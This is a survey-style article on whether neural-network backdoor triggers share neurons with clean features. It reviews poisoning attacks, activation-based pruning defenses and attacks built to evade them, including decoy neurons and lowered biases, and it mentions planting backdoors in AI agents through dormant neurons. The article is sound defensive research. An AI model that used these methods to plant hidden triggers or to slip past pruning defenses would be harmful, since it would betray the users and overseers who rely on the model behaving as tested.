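# Do backdoor triggers share neurons with clean features in trained networks?

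## What a backdoor is and what it means for it to share a neuron

A backdoor is hidden behavior in a trained neural network. The network works as users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a trigger, a pattern or property that an attacker has chosen, the network does what the attacker wants, such as mistaking one person's face for another's. Attackers can insert backdoors because training is expensive, so many users download a trained network, pay a company to train one, or gather training data from sources they don't control. Testing the network on ordinary data doesn't reveal the backdoor, because it activates only when the trigger is present.

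Removing a backdoor from a network while keeping the rest intact is easy if the parts that respond to the trigger do nothing else. It is harder if those parts also help classify ordinary images. Researchers measure this overlap in several ways, which sometimes give different results.

### Neurons, channels and poisoned data

Most of the networks in this literature classify images. Such a network passes the image through a stack of layers, and layer $i$ computes

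$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the output of the previous layer (for the first layer, the image), and the weights $w_i$ and biases $b_i$ are numbers that training adjusts. The function $\phi$ is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry of $a_i$ is the output, or activation, of one neuron. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, call a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when it equals zero.

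In a convolutional layer, a small block of weights called a filter slides over the image and produces a map of outputs called a channel. Here, a filter and its channel together count as one neuron, and pruning it means setting the filter's weights to zero. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, use "neuron" only for the smaller pieces inside a filter, so they can hold that backdoor and clean neurons are separate even when one filter contains both. Under the definition used here, that filter is a shared neuron.

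An attacker usually plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker picks some fraction of the examples (the poisoning rate), replaces each image $x$ with a version $\delta(x)$ that contains the trigger, and replaces its label $y$ with $S(y)$, most often a single target class. In clean-label poisoning the labels stay correct, so $S(y) = y$. Training then runs as normal, and the network learns both the original task and the backdoor. An attacker who controls the training process can also change the training objective or edit the weights directly.

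Liu and colleagues rebuilt an early attack on face recognition in which the trigger is a particular pair of sunglasses. Their data held 100 images of each of 1,283 people. They pasted the sunglasses onto the faces of 180 randomly selected people, relabeled those images as one target person, and trained the network. Its clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free test inputs it classifies correctly, was 97.8%. Its attack success rate, the share of trigger inputs on which it does what the attacker wants, was 100%, because it identified every test face with the sunglasses as the target. A good defense lowers the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy.

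### Two claims about where a backdoor sits

The dormant-neuron premise is that the neurons carrying a backdoor are dormant on clean inputs. It came from activation measurements on poisoned networks in 2017 and 2018, and it remained in use after the defenses that first relied on it. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) finds backdoor neurons by perturbing weights instead of looking for inactivity, but it still explains why this works by assuming that these neurons output close to zero on clean samples. Defenders measure dormancy as an average over many clean inputs, so in practice "dormant" describes any neuron whose average activation is at or near zero.

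Separability is a weaker claim. It holds if removing some set of neurons ends the backdoor and leaves clean accuracy nearly intact, however active those neurons are. Every pruning defense needs something like it. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, the first assumption Zheng, Tang and colleagues make is that an infected network contains at least one neuron whose removal weakens the backdoor by more than some threshold, which they call a prerequisite for all pruning defenses. This assumption is still weaker than separability because it doesn't specify how the removal affects clean inputs.

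The premise nearly implies separability. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every clean input passes nothing to the next layer on those inputs, so deleting it leaves every clean prediction unchanged. But a neuron whose average output is only near zero may still fire strongly on a few unusual images and matter a good deal to the predictions for those images.

A dispensable neuron need not be inactive on clean images. Later layers may give its output little weight, or other neurons may supply the same information. If the backdoor relies on such neurons, a defender who looks for inactive ones will miss it, but deleting the right active ones will remove it. Liu and colleagues themselves described two mechanisms that would need no inactive neurons. A trigger could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or it could drive an already active neuron harder, since a ReLU output has no upper limit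 and later layers can react to how strongly a neuron fires.

A backdoor can be separable from the clean task even when the two share much of the network. The defense in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) assumes that a shared backbone supports both tasks, and it prunes only among the components outside that backbone. On this assumption, the backdoor also needs some of those outside components, so removing them is enough to disable it. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning*, Li and colleagues go further and leave the shared part out of their model of training, arguing that attackers design backdoors not to disturb clean performance. That argument looks too weak, because two tasks can use the same edge detectors in the early layers without disturbing each other.

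### Four measures of sharing

The simplest measure is average activation. For neuron $k$ and a set of inputs $D$,

$$\bar a_k(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} a_k(x)$$

and one computes it once on clean inputs and once on trigger inputs. (A channel produces a map, so one first reduces the map to a single number, for instance its mean or its maximum.) The premise predicts a clean average near zero and a high trigger average. If both averages are well above zero, the neuron counts as shared by this measure. A defender can compute the clean half without knowing the trigger. For the other half the defender needs a substitute: *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a pruning rule that first reconstructs a likely trigger and then removes neurons in order of the absolute difference between their two averages.

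Trigger-activated change, or TAC, compares each image with its own triggered copy. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define it for channel $k$ of layer $l$ as

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x)) \right\|_2$$

where $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's map for image $x$ and the double bars give the size of the difference between the two maps. Taking the size discards the sign, so a rise on some images cannot cancel a fall on others. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, use a signed version in which rises and falls do cancel, and values from the two versions are not interchangeable. There is a further catch in the original formula, which takes the channel's output before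 the ReLU. A neuron whose weighted sum moves from −5 to −1 gets a sizable TAC even though the ReLU turns both values into zero.

Computing TAC requires the real trigger, which a defender does not have, so it is a research tool. Iwahana and colleagues call it an "oracle metric" and report that the rankings defenders compute without the trigger often agree poorly with it. A high TAC shows that a neuron responds to the trigger, but not whether clean predictions also depend on that neuron or whether the response affects anything later in the network.

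A more direct approach is to remove a filter and see what gets worse. The yardstick is the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the penalty that training tries to lower, which is large when the network gives little probability to the label in question. Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, define a clean loss and a backdoor loss for a network $F$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cl}(F) = \mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(F(x), y)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{bd}(F) = \mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(F(\delta(x)), S(y))]$$

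Writing $F_{-(l,i)}$ for the network without filter $i$ of layer $l$, the clean loss change (CLC) and backdoor loss change (BLC) are

$$\mathrm{CLC} = \mathcal{L}_{cl}(F_{-(l,i)}) - \mathcal{L}_{cl}(F), \qquad \mathrm{BLC} = \mathcal{L}_{bd}(F_{-(l,i)}) - \mathcal{L}_{bd}(F)$$

A positive CLC means that removing the filter worsens clean predictions, and a positive BLC means that removing it weakens the backdoor. A filter with both values clearly above zero is shared in the most literal sense. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning* calls such a filter "hybrid", to distinguish it from backdoor, clean and redundant filters.

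In the work on channel Lipschitzness, "CLC" stands for channel Lipschitz constant, which is unrelated to the CLC used here. In the pre-activation paper, Zheng and colleagues measure the loss on trigger inputs against the true label, then subtract in the opposite order. A positive value still marks a backdoor neuron, but the result can differ from BLC. Suppose a trigger makes the network call a cat an airplane, and removing one neuron makes it call the triggered cat a truck. BLC goes up because the attack has failed, even though the network is no closer to answering "cat".

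To measure the similarity of internal representations, one collects a whole layer's activations into a vector for each input and compares the vectors for triggered and clean inputs by distance, by angle, or by plotting them. *UNIT* (2024) makes this comparison for selected backdoor neurons in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The two groups were indistinguishable in a clean network, but triggered images produced much larger activations in a backdoored one. *UNIT* calls this gap between activations "separability", which is different from the existence of a removable set of neurons.

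Some attackers deliberately make the features of triggered inputs resemble those of clean inputs. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that they do this by adding a training penalty that shrinks the distance between the two. This entangles the features, but only up to a point. The network's answer depends only on its last hidden layer, so if a cat image had the same representation there with and without the trigger, the network would still call the triggered image a cat. Some neurons in that layer must therefore change when the trigger appears, although the triggered image's representation can come to resemble those of clean images from the target class. A similarity score for the layer does not identify which neurons change.

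### How the measures can disagree

The table below shows four neurons in one layer, with numbers invented for illustration. TAC is measured after the ReLU so that it can be compared with the averages.

| Neuron | Average activation, clean | Average activation, trigger | TAC | CLC | BLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| B | 2.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
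| D | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Neuron A behaves as the dormant-neuron premise predicts. Neuron B matters nearly as much to the backdoor, and removing it has almost no effect on clean accuracy, but it is active on clean inputs. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first would have to remove C before reaching B, and clean accuracy depends on C.

Judged by average activation, B, C and D look shared, but judged by the loss changes, only C is. C is also the only neuron that would be missed using TAC, because the trigger barely changes its activation, though it may supply a steady signal that both tasks need. Across the layer, the two vectors of averages point in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical direction), but the distance between them is 5.2, which is greater than the clean vector's length of 3.6. A researcher could therefore report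 that the representations are similar or that they are far apart, depending on the measure used.

D has almost the same activations as B, but removing it changes nothing. Either the next layer doesn't use D's output, or another neuron has the same effect and compensates when D is removed. We cannot tell from the table which is true, and the two cases are very different for a defender.

### Activity, contribution and redundancy

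Activity is a poor guide to contribution even in networks without backdoors. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the predicted class. A very active channel could be lowering that score. Making the network lose a class took fewer deletions when channels were chosen by contribution than when they were chosen by activation. Selectivity for one kind of input is no better a guide to importance. In the CIFAR-10 networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), the channels most selective for a class tended to matter slightly less when removed (a rank correlation of −0.428), mostly because of the early layers. That result concerns class selectivity rather than trigger selectivity,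 but it is a reason not to treat a high TAC as proof that a neuron drives the backdoor.

CLC and BLC avoid this problem because they measure effects, but they remove only one filter at a time, so they can miss filters that compensate for one another. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied six neurons that lead a language model to follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They switched off nearly everything else in the layers concerned, removed the six in every combination, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. With all six present, the divergence was 0.06. Removing any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing all six raised it to 4.56. If these six had carried a backdoor, each would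 have had a BLC near zero, like neuron D. Not every group has this redundancy. In another, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The same problem arises on the clean side, where removing any one of several neurons with a CLC near zero may be harmless, but removing them all may do severe damage. In *Rethinking Pruning*, Li and colleagues warn that the effect of pruning several filters is nonlinear, so single-filter values are not enough to decide which filters to prune together. In *PBP*, a defense for malware classifiers, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) also acknowledge that scoring neurons one at a time ignores joint effects and can pick out the wrong ones. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) offers a game-theoretic measure that accounts for interactions between neurons but requires a lot of computation.

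The measured effect of removing a neuron also depends on how it is removed. Setting a neuron to zero makes sense if its value is normally zero. If its value is normally around 2.4, zeroing it gives later layers an input that may never have occurred in training, which may cause part of the rise in loss. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found, again in language models, that zeroing neurons and replacing their values with ones from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. A CLC obtained by zeroing may therefore overstate how much an active neuron contributes to clean predictions.

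Separability is a claim about sets of neurons, so scores for single neurons can't settle it. The direct test is to remove a whole set and measure clean accuracy and attack success rate again. If removing one set lowers the attack success rate enough to disable the backdoor and preserves clean accuracy, the backdoor is separable in that network. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence against separability, because a layer of 512 channels has $2^{512}$ subsets and a pruning method tries very few of them.

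## The first evidence for separate backdoor neurons, 2017 and 2018

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) sket​ched a simple backdoor for an attacker who could change a network's architecture. A second, smaller network would run beside the original and look for the trigger, and a final layer would override the normal answer whenever the trigger appeared. The paper ruled this design out because the user normally chooses the architecture and the attacker can change only the weights. Gu and colleagues instead trained standard networks on poisoned data and looked inside them for something like the separate trigger detector. The dormant-neuron premise comes from their findings.

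### Trigger detectors in two networks

Gu and colleagues' first network classified handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. In one version of the attack, they labeled each triggered image with the next digit up, so a 3 with the trigger became a 4. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor, and it gave the attacker's label to 99.44% of triggered digits. When they plotted the first-layer filters as images, some looked like dedicated trigger detectors.

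This judgment is based on how the filters look, without a measurement of how they respond to clean digits. A filter slides over the whole image, so one that detects a bright pixel in the corner also passes over every pen stroke. It will respond to those strokes too unless its weights cancel out the surrounding brightness.

The second network detected traffic signs in American road photographs and classified them as stop signs, speed limit signs or warning signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note. This time the first layer had no filters that looked dedicated to the trigger. Gu and colleagues suggested that this was partly because signs and stickers appear in the photographs at many sizes and angles, and that the network may therefore build up its trigger detector over several layers.

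They then averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, over clean images and over triggered images, and subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons stood out in the difference. According to the paper, these neurons fire if and only if the trigger is present, and the trigger does not affect the others. This network gave triggered signs a random wrong label, and its accuracy was 86.4% on clean images and 1.3% on triggered ones.

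The claim about the other neurons looks too strong. The 2019 journal version of *BadNets* plots the differences on a scale that appears to run from about −20 to 40, which would mean that some neurons became less active when the trigger appeared. That wouldn't be surprising even in a network without a backdoor, since a sticker covers part of the sign.

### Amplifying the backdoor neurons

People often reuse an image network by keeping its convolutional layers and retraining the fully connected layers for a new task. Gu and colleagues did this with their backdoored network, using clean photographs of Swedish traffic signs in five classes. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained in the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor survived in a weakened form. The same three groups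 of neurons fired when the trigger appeared.

If these neurons carry only the backdoor, making them fire more strongly should lower accuracy on triggered signs and hardly affect accuracy on clean ones. Gu and colleagues tested this by multiplying the neurons' input weights in the American network by a factor $k$, then repeated the retraining for Swedish signs at each value of $k$.

| $k$ | Accuracy on clean signs (%) | Accuracy on signs with the trigger (%) | Difference (points) |
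|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

Accuracy on triggered signs halved, which is good evidence that these neurons help drive the backdoor. But clean accuracy also fell, by 15.5 points. (The paper's running text puts the clean loss at $k = 20$ at 3%, while its table gives 6.6 points.)

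Does the clean loss mean that the neurons were not silent on clean signs after all? That depends on a detail that the two versions of the paper describe differently. The 2017 version has the attacker multiply only the input weights, while Gu and colleagues in 2019 multiply the biases too. For a ReLU neuron with input $x$, weights $w$ and bias $b$, the two procedures give

$$\max(0,\; k\,w \cdot x + b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0,\; k\,(w \cdot x + b)) = k \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

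If $w \cdot x = 2$ and $b = -5$ on a clean image, the neuron doesn't fire, because 2 − 5 is negative. Multiplying only the weights by 10 gives 20 − 5 = 15, so the neuron now fires, and the drop in clean accuracy could be a side effect of the amplification. Multiplying the bias as well gives −30, and the neuron still doesn't fire. In that case the retrained layers would receive the same clean inputs at every $k$, and clean accuracy would vary only by chance between training runs, but it falls at every step of the table, which doesn't look like chance.

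If the 2019 description is the right one, at least some of these neurons were active on some clean Swedish signs, though perhaps only weakly. The plotted clean averages in this layer go up to about 50 in the American network. On that scale, an average of 0.5 is hard to tell from zero, even though 100 times that average would reach the top of the scale.

The switch from American to Swedish signs complicates this further, because neurons that are inactive on American signs may be active on Swedish ones. One of the stickers was a yellow square, and Sweden uses yellow on many signs where most of Europe uses white, though American warning signs are yellow too. Even if the neurons were active, clean predictions may not have depended on them, since a few very large inputs might simply have made training harder. Deleting the neurons would have tested this better, but the experiment only amplified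 them.

### The spare-capacity argument

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues, two of whom had also co-written *BadNets*, attributed the separate neurons to spare capacity. A backdoored network performs about as well on clean inputs as a network without a backdoor, and it also learns to respond to the trigger, so clean inputs can't require the network's full capacity. They concluded that the attack takes over neurons that clean inputs leave dormant.

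Three papers give good support to the first half of this argument. In *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021), models had to learn a considerably more complex decision function to acquire a backdoor, and some less flexible models resisted the backdoor while keeping high clean accuracy. The range of models that did both shrank when the attacker poisoned more data or used a larger or more visible trigger. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) reports that a backdoor was easy to insert when a model's embedding and hidden layers had 100 or more dimensions and harder below that, although the smaller models were also worse at their main task. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of triggers for image classifiers, also found large models more vulnerable.

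The inference from spare capacity to dormant neurons is weaker. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) formalize spare capacity as a problem's memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which a classifier can give arbitrary labels while still classifying all ordinary data correctly. Their account describes what a whole family of classifiers can represent and doesn't mention neurons.

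Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Suppose that each input is a list of $d$ numbers, but that all clean inputs lie in a subspace with fewer than $d$ dimensions. The attacker picks a trigger $\eta$ at right angles to that subspace and adds it to the input. If $\operatorname{sign}(w^* \cdot x)$ is a correct classifier, with $w^*$ inside the subspace, then

$$\hat h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(w^* \cdot x + c\,\eta \cdot x)$$

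is a backdoored one. On clean inputs $\eta \cdot x = 0$, so no prediction changes, whatever the value of $c$. On a triggered input $x + \eta$, the last term becomes $c\,\|\eta\|^2$, and a large enough $c$ overrides the correct answer. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough clean and poisoned examples, a learner that minimizes its training error will very probably acquire such a backdoor. When $d$ is large enough, even a random direction makes a good trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know which subspace the clean data occupy.

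A network can have plenty of spare capacity and no dormant neurons, because the spare capacity can be a direction across many neurons that is dormant on clean inputs. For example, two neurons might always have equal outputs on clean inputs, such as both 1, both 2, or both 3. Their difference is then always zero, so a trigger that makes one output 3 and the other 1 creates a signal that no clean input produces. The next layer can use that signal for a backdoor even though both neurons are always active.

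### Pruning by clean activity

If backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs, a defender can find them without seeing the trigger. Liu and colleagues turned this into a procedure. The defender runs clean validation inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average, and measures clean accuracy after each deletion. The deletions stop when accuracy has dropped by more than a set limit, which Liu and colleagues put at 4 points. The procedure needs no training, so it takes little compute.

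They describe three phases of pruning. The first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, which affects neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate. The second removes neurons that only triggered inputs activate, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. The third removes neurons that clean inputs activate, and the defender stops when clean accuracy starts to drop. That drop is the only available signal to stop, because the defender can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger and so can't tell when the second phase ends.

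Liu and colleagues tried this on three attacks. The first was on the face-recognition network with the sunglasses trigger. The second was on a speech network that identified spoken digits from images of their sound frequencies. Its trigger was a noise pattern meant to make the network answer with the next digit up, and its training set held 3,000 clean recordings and 300 poisoned ones. The third was on a traffic-sign network. They rebuilt the random-label attack from *BadNets*, with a Post-it note as the trigger, and added a poisoned copy of every training image.

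| Network | Trigger | Attack success before pruning (%) | Attack success after pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Sunglasses | 99 | 0 |
| Speech | Noise pattern | 77 | 13 |
| Traffic signs | Post-it note | 98 | 35 |

The traffic-sign figures use a different scale from the other two. That attack had no target class, so Liu and colleagues defined success as $1 - A_{\text{trigger}}/A_{\text{clean}}$, where $A$ is accuracy. A sticker can cause some mistakes even in a network without a backdoor. In *BadNets*, one such traffic-sign network was 90.0% accurate on clean images and 82.0% on images with a sticker, which is 9% on this scale. The 35% success rate that remained is well above that, so part of the backdoor probably survived.

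In all three networks, the attack success rate stayed high through most of the pruning, then fell sharply once the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point. For the face network, this is strong evidence of separability, since removing one set of neurons ended the attack with little loss of clean accuracy. It also shows that clean classification needed only a small part of the layer.

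The late fall in the attack's success rate is odd if backdoor neurons are completely inactive on clean inputs. The procedure ranks neurons only by clean activity, so inactive backdoor neurons should be mixed with unused neurons at the bottom of the ranking, and the defender should start deleting backdoor neurons early. The backdoor neurons may have been slightly active on clean inputs and so ranked above the unused ones. Alternatively, the backdoor may have had redundant neurons and kept working until most of them were deleted. The pruning curves fit either explanation.

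### Limits of the early evidence

Three networks are a small sample, particularly when the defender prunes only one layer in each. All three were convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and some of the researchers who confirmed the *BadNets* finding had also made it. Liu and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features more sparsely, so deleting a neuron there has more effect. A trigger may also be easiest to separate from clean features in that layer. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) compared triggered images with clean images of the target class and found that, for most attacks, their features overlapped less in deep layers than in early ones. The lack of first-layer trigger detectors in the original traffic-sign network fits this pattern.

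The triggers in these attacks were also easy to learn. Sunglasses, a Post-it note and a fixed noise pattern look or sound much the same each time, and little in the clean data resembles them. Triggers also appeared in half of the traffic-sign training images and about 14% of the face images. A network trained on so many examples of one distinctive pattern is likely to develop neurons for it. A faint trigger, or one that resembles features of the target class, might not produce the same separation.

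Relying on average activations is another weak point. In the face data, a neuron that responds to only one of the 1,283 people, with an output of 50 on each of that person's images, averages about 0.04 over the whole dataset, so it would be among the first pruned. The stopping rule wouldn't protect that person either, because if everyone has the same number of test images, a 4-point loss in accuracy is enough to misidentify about 50 people every time. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compared several ways of summarizing activations and found that the peak value best separated triggered images from clean ones, which is a reason to doubt that averages capture all the relevant differences.

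Retraining provides another test of whether backdoor neurons are silent on clean images. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every clean image, training on those images does not change its weights, because the updates are all zero. Liu and colleagues used this to explain why retraining alone often fails to remove a backdoor. Retraining without pruning barely reduced attack success on traffic signs (99.1% to 92.1%) and only partly reduced it on speech (77% to 43.5%), but it eliminated it on faces (100% to 0%). The result on faces is hard to explain if the backdoor neurons were strictly silent, although retraining also changes earlier layers and could have stopped the trigger's signal from reaching those neurons.

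Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), got a very different result with the same face dataset and type of network. Their trigger was a white square, and after one round of retraining on a sample of clean data, the attack still succeeded 95.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues had retrained until the network stopped improving, so either the trigger or the amount of retraining could explain the difference.

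*Neural Cleanse* also contains an early test of the premise by a separate team. Wang and colleagues poisoned four image classifiers using the *BadNets* method and looked at the second-to-last layer, where they picked out the 1% of neurons whose activations differed most between clean and triggered images. These neurons alone were enough to keep the attack working. Yet they were not silent on clean images:

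| Classifier | Average activation, clean images | Average activation, triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.19 | 4.74 |
| German traffic signs | 42.86 | 304.05 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 137.21 | 1,172.29 |
| Faces, 65 people | 5.38 | 25.88 |

The backdoor neurons' average activations on clean inputs are between 12% and 25% of those on triggered inputs, so a search for inactive neurons might miss these neurons. When Wang and colleagues applied the defense of Liu and colleagues to their traffic-sign network, the network's performance dropped rapidly.

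The idea that backdoor neurons are separate held up better in these networks than the idea that they are dormant, but the result depended on the layer. Wang and colleagues reconstructed a likely trigger from each network and deleted the neurons that responded to it most. In the larger face network, doing this in the second-to-last layer cut attack success to 1.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. They attributed this drop to the layer's small size, saying that the clean and backdoor functions were heavily mixed in its 160 neurons. When they pruned the last convolutional layer, attack success dropped below 1% in all four networks, clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points, and they never had to remove more than 8% of the neurons. Liu and colleagues had to delete 68% to 82%, which suggests that most of those deletions were unrelated to the backdoor.

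*Fine-Pruning* describes an attack that defeats this pruning by training the backdoor into active neurons. Later papers still often repeated the early finding as a general fact. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) describes backdoor neurons as "usually dormant" on clean samples. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) uses the idea in an attack, planting backdoors in AI agents by rewriting the weights of dormant neurons. It acknowledges that these neurons are candidates for pruning, but adds that knowing a neuron has little effect on ordinary predictions isn't enough to tell whether a particular pruning rule will remove the backdoor.

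## The pruning-aware attack: a backdoor confined to active neurons

Liu and colleagues showed that pruning works against three ordinary attacks, then asked how an attacker who expected pruning would respond. Their pruning-aware attack trains the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs activate and leaves the defender many harmless inactive neurons to delete.

The attack requires control over training, so Liu and colleagues assume the attacker is a company the user has paid to train the network. The company must return a network with the architecture the user asked for, and it never sees the inputs the user holds back for testing and pruning.

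### Decoy neurons

The attacker first trains the network on clean data and prunes neurons that are dormant on that data, then retrains the smaller network on poisoned data. If clean accuracy or the attack success rate is too low, the attacker restores one neuron and retrains, repeating this until both are high enough. The network has then learned both the clean task and the backdoor without most of the dormant neurons that an ordinary backdoor could have used.

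This smaller network has the wrong architecture, so the attacker puts the pruned neurons back with their old weights and lowers their biases. A ReLU neuron outputs $\max(0, w \cdot a + b)$, so a low enough $b$ keeps it at zero on clean inputs. Without the lower biases, some restored neurons might fire, because retraining may have altered the outputs of earlier layers.

Liu and colleagues call the restored neurons decoys. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first will delete the decoys, which affects neither clean predictions nor the backdoor. Only neurons that clean inputs activate then remain, so further pruning lowers clean accuracy. The decoys don't look suspicious, since an honestly trained network would also have dormant neurons with these weights.

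### Pruning the altered networks

Liu and colleagues tried the attack on their face, speech and traffic-sign networks. On faces and speech, clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of the ordinary attack's, and the backdoor worked about as often. On traffic signs, clean accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 84.9% for the ordinary attack, and attack success was 89.9%, compared with 99.1%.

In the last convolutional layer of the face network, about 84% of the neurons were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, and both activated the same remaining neurons. The attack confined activity to about 3% of the layer in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech network, or about 38 of the speech layer's 256 neurons.

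Pruning by activity now failed on all three networks. In the face network, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor weakened. On speech, clean accuracy and attack success declined together. Pruning had cut the ordinary speech attack to 13% with a 4-point loss of clean accuracy, but the same protection against the pruning-aware attack meant a 55% loss. On traffic signs, attack success stayed high while clean accuracy fell, which means the network still responded to the trigger. Attack success there is measured relative to clean accuracy, so a network that ignored the trigger would score near zero, however badly it read signs.

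These results show that the attack moved the backdoor out of the least active neurons, so backdoors don't always rely on dormant neurons. They don't show how far the backdoor and clean tasks shared individual neurons. In the face network, the defender pruned neurons that clearly mattered to clean predictions before the backdoor weakened, so the backdoor didn't need those neurons. It may have depended on a few very active neurons among those left. In the speech network, performance on both tasks declined together, which could happen if most neurons served both tasks or if separate clean and backdoor neurons were mixed together in the ranking. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how removing each neuron affected the two tasks, which would have distinguished these cases. They also pruned in only one order, so removing some other set of neurons might still have disabled the backdoor with little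 loss of clean accuracy.

A second attack designed to evade pruning, described in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, had a similar effect. In a network that read German traffic signs, the defense pruned clean neurons before backdoor neurons. Clean accuracy collapsed. Attack success rose because the backdoor's signal was now stronger relative to the remaining signals.

### How one neuron can serve two tasks

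A backdoor can share a neuron with a clean feature if the trigger makes the neuron fire more strongly than clean inputs do. Suppose that a neuron used to tell cats from dogs has an output $a$ between 0 and 3 on clean inputs, and that the trigger raises $a$ to 10. The network chooses the class with the highest score, and the scores are 1.5 for cats, $a$ for dogs and $2a - 4$ for airplanes, the attacker's target. On clean inputs, the network answers "cat" when $a$ is below 1.5 and "dog" when it is above. The airplane score exceeds the dog score only when $a$ is above 4, which never happens without the trigger. At $a = 10$, the scores are 1.5, 10 and 16, so the network answers "airplane".

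A trigger can also work by suppressing a neuron. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, give a small example. Their subject is watermarks, which are backdoors that a model's owner plants in order to recognize stolen copies. Their network takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The trigger is $x_2 = -1$, which should make the network answer 1 whatever $x_1$ is. Writing $R$ for the ReLU, the network computes

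$$y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1\big)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its output is above 0.5 exactly when the sum inside it is positive, and in that case the network predicts 1.

On clean inputs, every ReLU's input is nonnegative, so the sum is $x_1 + 2x_2 - (x_2 + 2) + 1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and every output is correct. With the trigger, $R(x_2)$ is 0 and $R(x_2 + 2)$ is 1. The sum becomes $x_1 - 1 + 1 = x_1$, which is positive, so the network outputs 1, as the attacker wants.

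| Neuron | Weight in the sum | Average activation, clean | Average activation, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R(x_1)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $R(x_2)$ | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $R(x_2 + 2)$ | −1 | 2.5 | 1 |

The neuron that drives the backdoor is $R(x_2 + 2)$. Its weight is negative, so it normally pushes the network toward outputting 0, and the trigger weakens that push. It is also by far the most active neuron on clean inputs, so a defender who prunes by activity would remove it last.

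Such a defender would first prune $R(x_1)$ or $R(x_2)$, which are tied for least active. Pruning $R(x_2)$ changes the clean sum to $x_1 - x_2 - 1$, which is never positive, so the network answers 0 to every clean input and is right half the time. The trigger still works perfectly because $R(x_2)$ was already zero on triggered inputs.

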